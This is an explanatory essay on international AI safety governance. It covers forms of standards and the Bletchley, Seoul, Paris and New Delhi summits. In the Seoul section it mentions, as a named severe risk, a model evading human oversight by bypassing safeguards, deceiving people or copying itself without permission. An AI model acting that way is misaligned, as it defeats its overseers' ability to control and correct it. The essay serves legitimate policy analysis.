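# International AI safety standards among rival powers, and what became of the Bletchley Park summits

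## What an international AI safety standard is, and who would have to agree

An international AI safety standard is a rule or method that several countries share for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to build, release or use. Governments held their first summit on AI safety in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The signatories accepted that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could do catastrophic harm, and they resolved to work together on the risks.

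People use "standard" to mean a political declaration, a voluntary commitment, a technical standard or a binding agreement. These differ in who writes them, what they require and what happens when someone breaks them. The differences are easier to see with an example, such as a rule that before a company releases a frontier model, someone must test whether the model would help a person make a biological weapon.

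### The same rule in four forms

A political declaration is a set of aims that officials negotiate, ministers or leaders approve, and governments publicly endorse. In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, the signatories named biotechnology among the areas that worried them most and agreed that frontier developers bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing. They did not promise that any specific test would be done before a given release.

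Whether such a text is binding depends mostly on what the governments that wrote it intended. Under the US State Department's regulations, published in eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), a document is not an international agreement if governments intend it to have political or moral weight but no legal force, whatever its title. The regulations cite as an example the Final Act of the Helsinki Conference, in which Cold War rivals set out principles for security in Europe. Vague wording is usually also a sign that a text isn't binding, as with a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system". But two equally general articles of the UN Charter do create obligations, because the states that wrote them intended them to.

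The International Law Commission, the UN body that works to codify international law, is drafting guidance on texts of this sort. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) gives the drafting committee's provisional definition, which is a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The committee added "as such" deliberately. Some members pointed out that a non-binding text can still help lawyers interpret a treaty, and a state can give it force in its own domestic law. So a declaration containing the biological rule would have some legal effect. But if a signatory released an untested model, the others would have no legal claim against it and could only protest and trust that government less the next time.

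Companies can adopt the rule themselves as a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. Sixteen companies did something close to this in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to hold it back if they cannot bring severe risks below a threshold. Each company sets that threshold, so the developer would decide how much biological help is too much. It would also judge whether its own model had given that much. It may change its approach later if it explains why in public.

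A company that broke its word would damage its reputation and might face stricter regulation. The law on agreements between states does not apply here, since the International Law Commission has left private entities out of its project. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' promises when the UK government announced them, but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the promises.

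A technical standard settles the narrower question of how to carry out the test. *Consumers and Standards*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a standard as a document that subject experts establish by consensus and a recognised body approves. ISO's national members nominate the experts, who draft the text in technical committees before it goes to a vote. For the biological rule, such a committee might specify which laboratory problems to give the model, whether to compare its help with what a person could find through an ordinary search, and what records the testers must keep. The committee would not normally decide whether a government should forbid the model's release.

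A developer can ignore a technical standard without breaking any law. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* explains that standards are normally voluntary and become technical regulations only when a regulatory authority refers to them. After that, a developer that skipped the biological test would face whatever penalty the regulator's own law provides. Experts can therefore write a standard without a vote in any parliament, and a regulator can later make it binding.

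Only a binding agreement puts states under an obligation in international law. Governments negotiate it, sign it and then usually ratify it, giving formal consent through their own constitutional procedures. They must then carry it out in good faith. Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969) sets out the general law on breach. One party to a two-sided treaty may suspend or terminate it if the other commits a material breach, and in a treaty with many members, the remaining parties can do the same by unanimous agreement. This remedy is awkward for a safety rule, because if one country releases an untested model, the others gain the right to stop testing theirs. A treaty on biological testing would need its own penalties to improve on this.

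One binding agreement on AI exists, but it has too few ratifications to take effect. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, calls its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the first legally binding treaty of its kind. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026. By late October, the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed only one ratification, by the EU in May. According to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The United States and the United Kingdom have signed it, but China has not. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no biological test.

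The convention also gives its members some choice about how to reach private companies. Three signatories took different approaches in declarations reproduced by the Dutch government. Norway will apply the convention's principles directly to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine refers only to "other appropriate measures". If a biological testing treaty allowed the same choice, one country could require a test by law while another adopted something much weaker.

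The four forms can also work together. Governments could declare that models should be tested for biological risk, companies could promise to test them, a standards committee could write the method, and a treaty could make the duty permanent. So far, governments have only agreed to work on a rule. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, which might cover a model's ability to help someone create weapons of mass destruction. China's representatives did not join them, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*.

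### Why one country's rule would not be enough

A national testing law would apply only within one country, but AI models cross borders. Someone in a country with strict rules can use a model trained and released in a country with lax ones, and a disease made with its help would spread regardless of either country's rules. The Bletchley signatories called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". The Chinese scholars Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) agree, and in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* they list biological misuse among the dangers that no country can manage alone. They particularly fear that small groups, or even individuals, could gain abilities that once belonged only to advanced state laboratories.

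Open-weight models make the problem harder. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and whoever has them can run the model. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model if a danger comes to light after release. Once it publishes them for download, it cannot recall the copies, so testing before release is its last chance to find a danger and hold the model back. One capable developer not bound by the rule could undo much of what the others had achieved.

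Commercial competition also makes agreement harder. A developer that delays a release for testing can fall behind a rival that does not, so every government has a reason to check what the others are doing before it imposes a standard on its own companies.

A national rule would still have some value. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months, so a country that tested the leading models properly would learn early what anyone might soon be able to download, though it could not prevent the download on its own. Some questions about AI safety also do not need a worldwide answer, and the Bletchley signatories expected approaches to differ with national circumstances and law. The case for a common rule is strongest where a single failure could hurt everyone, and biological weapons are one of the clearest examples.

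### Who would have to agree, and what each controls

Political scientists call a world multipolar when it has several independent centres of power and none can impose rules on the rest. That describes AI reasonably well in late 2026, although the centres are very unequal and each controls something different.

The United States has the strongest position. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the most capable public models, are American, and so were nine of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments. American firms also design most of the advanced chips used to train frontier models, although factories in Asia manufacture them, and Washington restricts the sale of these chips abroad through export controls. A US requirement to run a biological test before release would cover most frontier models at once, while an agreement among all other countries without the US would leave out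 the models most likely to fail the test.

China has the best open-weight models. They are some months behind the American leaders, but the lag matters less than it might seem for the biological rule, because a model can be dangerous without being the world's best, and nobody can withdraw it after publication. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 in Seoul. Beijing signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not among the governments and companies that the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists as backing joint testing at the same summit.

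Xiao and colleagues maintain that no framework for governing AI can be effective without both China and the United States. They write from a university in Beijing and have an obvious interest in China being included. But they are right about biological testing, because developers in either country could release a model that the whole world can use. An agreement between the two countries would still not cover developers elsewhere, and the Seoul signatories included companies from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

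The European Union's leverage comes from its market. Its AI Act applies to companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. The EU can therefore make a test a condition of doing business with European customers. A developer can avoid complying by staying out of Europe, and the EU has no comparable power over what it releases elsewhere.

The United Kingdom, France, India, Japan and Singapore are among a looser group of middle powers, states that influence AI policy but don't have the leading developers. British ministers told Parliament in 2023 that they had launched the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. By the time of the Seoul summit, Japan, Singapore and the United States had institutes too. Ten countries and the EU, but not China, then agreed to coordinate their research in the *Seoul Statement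 of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government.

These countries can learn what a model does by testing it, but testing doesn't give them control over it. British scientists might discover that an American model gives real help with a pathogen, but only the company or Washington could stop the model's release in the United States. The Seoul text reflects this limit by repeatedly referring to a company's "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Middle powers can also bring the others together, and all five summit hosts come from this group.

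Most states have neither a frontier AI developer nor an institute able to examine a frontier model, and they mainly use AI made by companies elsewhere. Only 28 of the UN's 193 members were among the original signatories at Bletchley, whereas 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration by 21 February 2026, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). States without developers could not carry out the biological rule themselves, but their support could give it legitimacy, and their people would share the harm if it failed. Their governments also have reason to ask for something in return, above all access to the technology.

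### The five summits

The hosts have changed the name of the summit each time. *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (Council of the European Union, 2025) treats the Paris summit as the successor to Bletchley and Seoul. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) counts New Delhi as the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's communications office, BAKOM, gives the dates of the fifth.

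| Place | Date | Official name |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit |
| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India-AI Impact Summit 2026 |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit 2027 |

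## What the Bletchley Declaration says and how it was agreed

A House of Lords committee suggested a British summit on AI in 2018, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. The idea resurfaced in May 2023, when the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and argued that Britain could lead an international meeting on governing AI. That month, all three signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit in June. Two envoys, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began formal talks with governments and companies in early September, about eight weeks before the meeting.

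British officials concentrated on two dangers from frontier AI, according to the UK government's introduction for the public, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). One was misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system no longer follows its developers' intentions. Officials left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and to bodies already working on them. They also wanted a small meeting of around 100 people, though about 150 came. The narrow scope probably made the diplomacy easier, because governments that disagree about privacy and free speech can still agree that nobody should get help with a biological weapon.

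The invitation to China, made during a row over alleged Chinese spying in Parliament, was harder to defend at home. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said Britain would engage with China where that served its national interest, according to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urged him in a letter to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). The South China Morning Post quotes her as writing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Other governments reportedly objected too (British Foreign Policy Group, 2023). Sunak's team thought any agreement would mean far less without China but did not know whether Beijing would accept, Ritchie and colleagues write. Beijing accepted and sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science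 and technology.

On the summit's first day, 1 November, ministers from every invited government met and agreed the declaration. On 2 November, Sunak hosted a smaller group of leaders, along with companies. The National (2023) listed the US, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN among those expected in person, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore due to join by video.

Wu's ministry announced that he had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, as Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Until then, China had appeared to leave after the first day, because Britain did not list it among the second day's "like-minded" participants and Wu was missing from the group photograph. It is less clear which meeting he attended. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) places him in the leaders' closed sessions, but the UK government's published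 programme (2023) also shows a parallel meeting of ministers under the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that China's presence might not be appropriate in some sessions. Reuters noted that protocol may also have played a part, since Wu was junior to the others there.

On the first day, Britain announced that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would hold the next full meeting in a year, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The summits had no founding treaty and no permanent staff, so without a willing host the process would have stopped. Planning two more meetings also allowed the participants to defer proposals they could not settle.

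### The declaration, clause by clause

The declaration has ten paragraphs. In the first three, the signatories describe what AI could do for health, education and the climate, and affirm that it should be safe and trustworthy. They also name problems that AI raises in daily life, such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, and call them all "critically important".

The fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as narrow systems with dangerous abilities, which might include a program that only designs proteins. The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the definition covers practically every leading model released since. If it means the day someone reads the text, a dangerous model drops out of the definition once better ones appear,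 even if people can still download it.

The declaration lists two sources of serious risk, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second roughly means that a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. This wording is milder than "loss of control", the phrase in the British introduction, and may have been easier for so many governments to accept. The signatories worry most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and frontier AI making disinformation worse. They do not mention extinction, although the company heads who had pressed Sunak for a summit had just signed a statement about it.

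In the fifth paragraph, the signatories resolve to work together but let each country regulate in its own way. Regulation could include "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". For example, if a model gave someone real help with a biological weapon, one government could class that amount of help as intolerable while another accepted it, and both would be complying with the declaration. A common safety standard would need a shared limit, or at least a shared way of measuring the help. But Britain would probably have won fewer signatures without the clause on national circumstances. The EU was negotiating a binding AI law, the US relied on voluntary measures and an executive order, and China had its own framework. None of them was likely to give up its own system for a text that Britain had only a few weeks to negotiate.

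The sixth paragraph covers cooperation beyond governments and help for developing countries. The seventh contains the sentence on developers' "particularly strong responsibility". But companies did not sign the declaration, and the governments did not say whom developers must answer to or what would count as failure. They only encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. A developer could meet this request by publishing even a poor plan.

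In the declaration's last three paragraphs, the governments say they will build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies in each country, support a research network and keep talking.

| Verb | Times used | What the signatories attach to it | What a government must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm or reaffirm | 6 | AI should be safe; understanding frontier risks is urgent; developers have a special responsibility | Nothing specific |
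| Welcome | 3 | Existing international work on AI; policies that help developing countries | Nothing specific |
| Encourage | 1 | Openness about plans to handle dangerous capabilities | Nothing beyond the encouragement |
| Resolve | 4 | Working together; widening cooperation on frontier risks; supporting a research network; sustaining dialogue and research | Take part, in a way it chooses |

None of these sentences creates a legal duty. The four with "resolve" are the closest to promises, and they create a political duty to keep cooperating. One other sentence covers domestic policy. It says the signatories' agenda "will focus on" building "respective risk-based policies across our countries", so a government with no policy on frontier AI would be acting inconsistently with what it signed. But the signatories set no deadline or minimum content for these policies. They also wrote "as appropriate"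 or "where appropriate" five times, so each government largely judges its own performance.

### The scientific report and the testing statement

On 2 November the governments also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it and offered to provide the staff (UK government, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks*, 2023). Participating countries would send representatives to an advisory panel. The writers would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. This restriction made the report easier to support, because a government could accept that a danger was growing without agreeing to a particular response. China supported the report, as did Mexico, which is not on the declaration's list of countries.

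The statement on safety testing went further, and fewer governments joined it. They were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, along with the EU. The companies that joined were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Neither China nor any Chinese company joined, and China's technology ministry declined to tell Reuters why.

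These governments agreed to help ensure that someone other than the developer tests frontier models, both before and after release. Each government would cover the models developed in its own country and plan to share the results with other countries where people would use those models, if it could do so safely. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) presented this as a break with the past, since until then only the companies had tested their own models.

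British officials described the agreement more strongly than its wording allows. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. But in the statement itself, published the same day by the UK government, participants only "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Governments said they "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in the ability to run the tests, and that they would work towards shared standards "in due course". No company promised to hold back a model until a government had tested it. Greg Clark, the MP who chaired the Commons science committee, welcomed the companies' agreement to give governments access, but told PoliticsHome that if officials found something dangerous, "the mechanism for acting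 has not been determined".

The participants also expected to test alongside governments with "aligned interests", which may help explain China's absence. Testers who look for biological or cyber dangers learn things that a state would not want a rival to know. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the summits as having two tracks, a large one that includes China and a smaller one for US allies. At Bletchley, rivals on the large track agreed that the danger was real, while plans to test models stayed on the smaller track.

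Participants discussed much stronger measures but put them off, agreeing to return to them in South Korea and France. According to the Chair's Summary, several wanted to eventually give the companies' voluntary commitments a legal footing. Some suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until it was proven safe, perhaps only once it reached certain capability thresholds. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to limit how often a system may fail. Participants also discussed an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure.

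They also agreed, by the same account, that the world needs common safety standards that scientists can measure. That is hard to reconcile with the declaration, in which the same governments had just kept the right to classify risks for themselves. But the Chair's Summary is Britain's record of the discussion, and the other governments did not negotiate it line by line. British officials did not record who made each proposal, so the summary is not evidence that Washington or Beijing supported any of the stronger ones.

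### How people judged it

The declaration was most often praised for getting the US and China to sign the same warning. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first time that all the leading AI nations had signed a joint commitment on global AI risk. It came a year after the US had cut off China's access to the most advanced chips. In *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, Sim quotes a foreign policy expert who hoped that AI, like climate change, could help to steady relations between the two countries.

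Sunak told reporters that some people had said Britain should not invite China and others that China would never agree to anything, and that "both were wrong". China's signature proved the second group wrong, but it could not disprove Truss's complaint that China would not keep its word. Her objection has less force against this declaration than it would against a treaty, because neither Beijing nor Washington promised much that it could break.

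Participants also disagreed about open-source models, which the declaration does not mention. At the summit, Wu called for making AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms, the South China Morning Post reported. The Chair's Summary records a debate about the particular safety risks of such models and their benefits for innovation and transparency. The issue matters a great deal for any rule about testing before release.

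Other critics thought the text too general to achieve much. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* called it a letter of intent and criticized the lack of steps towards regulation. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, wanted binding requirements on the companies and called Sunak an "inaction man". Sunak had argued in a speech a few days before the summit that governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Chatham House, in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), had not expected a new regulatory framework but thought the summit could still be an important first step. That was a fair standard for a first meeting, and governments did take up the idea of thresholds in Seoul six months later. But not yet understanding the technology is a better reason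 to delay detailed rules than to leave out a deadline for writing them.

Critics complained before the summit opened that its agenda should extend beyond frontier AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. British officials replied that they did not mean to minimise other harms, but that existing bodies were better placed to handle them. The Council of Europe, for example, was already negotiating its treaty on AI and human rights. The signatories named bias and privacy in the declaration, and many participants insisted on tackling such harms as urgently as frontier risks. However, the plan of action near the end of the text is expressly for "frontier AI risk", so the declaration offered little more than acknowledgement to people mainly concerned about harms such as biased hiring systems.

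The complaint about who attended is harder to answer. Only three of the 28 countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are African, yet *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) argues that some AI risks fall disproportionately on less developed countries. China had appealed to such countries the month before the summit with its Global AI Governance Initiative, which *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as based on equality among all states.

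Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that open membership makes a summit harder to manage and can weaken its results, but that an exclusive group loses legitimacy. Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI work with African institutions, and the signatories resolved to include more countries in their cooperation. The UK government lists only one later addition to the declaration, New Zealand, which joined in October 2024.

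## How the summits changed from Seoul to Geneva

Since the summits have no permanent staff or voting rules, each host picks the name, sets the agenda and guest list, and drafts the closing text. Other governments can lobby the host over the wording, but they have no procedure for forcing an amendment, so each one signs or stays out. Nobody is responsible for following up on the previous summit's promises, so a promise lapses if the next host leaves it off the agenda, without any government having to oppose it.

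The meetings themselves may settle very little. By the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened, all the EU's member governments had voted to endorse its closing statement, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). In New Delhi a year later, the host was still collecting signatures on the last day. According to Common Dreams, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, told reporters that there was already a "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of countries.

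### Seoul: a deadline for defining severe risk

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit in May 2024, and governments agreed two main texts there. Leaders of the EU and the same ten countries that had backed joint testing at Bletchley adopted the first, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), on 21 May. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", supported the creation of more AI safety institutes and noted the promises that companies had just made. They also wanted cooperation on AI to promote democratic values, which would have been awkward for Beijing to endorse.

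Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further the next day. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. Or it might evade human oversight by bypassing its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The statement was much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration.

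The ministers then planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe if nobody took precautions, and to define the abilities that could make a model that dangerous. They hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France.

At Bletchley, governments had kept the freedom to classify risks. Shared thresholds would have limited that freedom without banning models that exceeded them. The ministers defined severe risk as what would follow "absent appropriate mitigations", so a developer might still have released a model above the thresholds if its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

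British officials made the promise sound firmer than it was, as they had done at Bletchley. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had written that they "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration", so a government could have kept its word by considering a proposal and rejecting it. Even so, the work on thresholds is the only safety work for which governments set themselves a date in any of the summits' main texts.

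Seoul was the first summit where governments tried to agree on what counted as too dangerous. China, one of the two countries whose agreement mattered most, sent officials, academics and company representatives, who joined the ministers' discussions on safety. But MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reported that China was not part of the agreements. British officials said only that they looked forward to continued engagement.

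### Paris: the deadline passes

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and co-hosted it with India. The closing *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists its signatories' six priorities: wider access to AI, ethical and safe AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, environmental sustainability and better-coordinated international governance.

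The Paris summit statement covers the earlier summits in one short paragraph, which commends Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and "note[s] the voluntary commitments launched there". The signatories agreed to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The statement does not mention thresholds, biological or chemical weapons, or models that evade oversight. It contains no proposals and sets no new date for any. It also does not mention the international scientific report, although the ministers in Seoul had looked forward to having the final version before Paris.

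Several things probably contributed to this. Britain and the United States had both changed governments since Seoul, and Donald Trump had been back in office for only three weeks. France had its own priorities. Thresholds are technically hard to define, and governments had given themselves less than nine months to do it. It is unclear which mattered most, but nobody had the job of bringing a draft to Paris or explaining why there wasn't one.

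On other subjects, the Paris signatories were more practical than those at Bletchley. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. Governments discussed AI's energy use at a summit for the first time. They welcomed an observatory on the subject at the International Energy Agency, whose head said it would open on 10 April, according to Climate Action. They also planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

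The published lists of signatories differ. The copy of the AI Action Summit (2025) text on the Canadian prime minister's website lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action counted 61 countries a few days after the summit. An earlier list mixed governments with the UN, the AI company Hugging Face and a French university. Every published list includes China and India but not Britain or the United States.

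### Why Britain and the United States refused

British officials said they agreed with much of the Paris statement. But in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that Britain was following Washington.

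Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought Britain was risking its credibility on AI safety. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal to sign, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with the Americans.

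The American refusal is harder to explain because Washington declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025) mentions reports that US officials had questioned the statement's wording, which was said to refer to "sustainable and inclusive AI".

Vice President JD Vance explained American thinking more broadly in his speech to the summit, *Remarks* (Vance, 2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse a promising technology. He also complained about the cost of EU rules on online content and privacy, and warned foreign governments not to tighten controls on American technology firms.

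He did not reject all international rules, however, and said the world needed regulatory regimes that would help people create AI technology instead of strangling it. He also warned that cheap technology from authoritarian states would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. Weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a capable model that anyone could download.

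The reported objection to the Paris statement's wording explains the refusal more plausibly than the speech does, since the statement would not have regulated any American company. The signatories had endorsed gender equality, sustainability and a new UN dialogue on governing AI. A year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, attacked "obsessions, such as climate or equity" and criticised the UN dialogue for its "general atmosphere of fear". This suggests that the Trump administration disliked the values in the Paris text more than any obligation the text would have created.

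### New Delhi: more signatures, fewer promises

India renamed the event again, to the AI Impact Summit, and opened it to the public. About 300,000 people attended, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), compared with about 150 at Bletchley. A senior Indian official described this as a deliberate effort to make the summit more democratic.

The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration, dated 18 and 19 February, has seven pillars, or "chakras": shared AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy-efficient and resilient systems. Each comes with at least one initiative that countries may join or use. The initiatives include a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy, a network of scientific institutions, and a playbook on training workers.

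The initiative closest to a safety standard is the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt. A government could find a test for biological risks there and still use an easier one, or ignore the collection.

The New Delhi declaration carefully avoids making demands. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its signatories "take note" of something six times. The words "safety", "risk" and "governance" do not appear. Its closest equivalent to Seoul's list of severe risks is a remark that better understanding of "potential security aspects remains important". The companies' separate commitments in New Delhi, to study how people use AI and improve it in neglected languages, were no closer to the earlier agenda.

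India released the text on 21 February, endorsed by 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations. The Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), gave the same figure in the second half of March. The signatories included Russia, Iran and Cuba, which had not signed any of the earlier texts.

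The United States also signed, which surprised people who had heard its delegation the day before. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He told other governments that looking after their own people did not mean joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. He welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but suspected it was largely cosmetic. Common Dreams concluded that Washington apparently would not endorse the declaration.

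This is less contradictory than it seems, because the declaration has no governing body, no rules and no mention of governance, and it refers to respecting national sovereignty. It also suited American commercial policy. Kratsios used his speech to announce loans, technical volunteers and other help for countries that buy American chips and models, which he presented as a route to national independence in AI. Brookings took the US signature as a possible sign that the administration is open to voluntary cooperation, even as it opposes binding rules. That may be right, but the declaration demands so little that signing it shows very little about what else the US would accept.

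Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its position in Paris. It refused to sign the Paris statement, saying the text was too vague on global governance and national security, but the New Delhi declaration was vaguer on both. British ministers may have changed their minds about what these statements are for, or they may have decided that a symbolic text did no harm. But Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, and its stated reasons explain only its refusal in Paris.

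China also signed, although *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) describes it as "all but absent" from the summit. Chinese New Year, which fell that week, or China's strategic rivalry with India could explain the small delegation. A signature is a poor guide to how much a country has taken part, since China signed in New Delhi after barely attending but had discussed safety in Seoul without signing.

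| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Severe risks named | Tasks with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Misuse, especially in biotechnology and cybersecurity; problems of control | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended but did not sign | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
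| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Refused | Signed | None | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February; 91 in total by 24 February | Signed | Signed | None | None |

### Did signatures rise because commitments fell?

One possible explanation for the pattern in the table is that hosts weakened each text to attract more countries. Vaishnaw's remark about maximising the number fits this well, as does the New Delhi wording, which was mild enough for the United States, China, Russia and Iran to endorse together.

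But the hosts also invited more participants, which alone could have increased the number of signatures, whatever the texts contained. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley, and every government in it signed. France had participants from more than 100 countries, and India opened its summit to almost everyone.

One way to separate the two explanations is to follow only the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley. Of these, 25 signed the ministerial statement in Seoul, the most demanding of the four texts, 22 are on the Canadian government's list for the much weaker Paris statement, and 26 signed in New Delhi. If weaker commitments were enough to persuade countries to sign, more of this group should have signed in Paris than in Seoul, but fewer did. The rise in the total came almost entirely from countries outside the original group. Around 60 of the New Delhi signatories had not signed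 at Bletchley.

So the guest list explains most of the growth. Weak commitments matter more for explaining which countries signed, especially whether the United States and China signed the same text. They have done so twice, at Bletchley and in New Delhi, and neither text set them a task with a deadline. When ministers in Seoul set a deadline, China did not sign. But the United States refused to sign in Paris even though that text had no such deadline, so removing the hard tasks does not guarantee that both will sign. Governments also object to language about values, even when it requires nothing of them.

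Four texts are too few to prove much, especially since the American government changed halfway through. Nobody has offered a text like Seoul's to a group as large as New Delhi's. Many countries without AI developers might well sign it, since its thresholds would mostly constrain companies in other countries.

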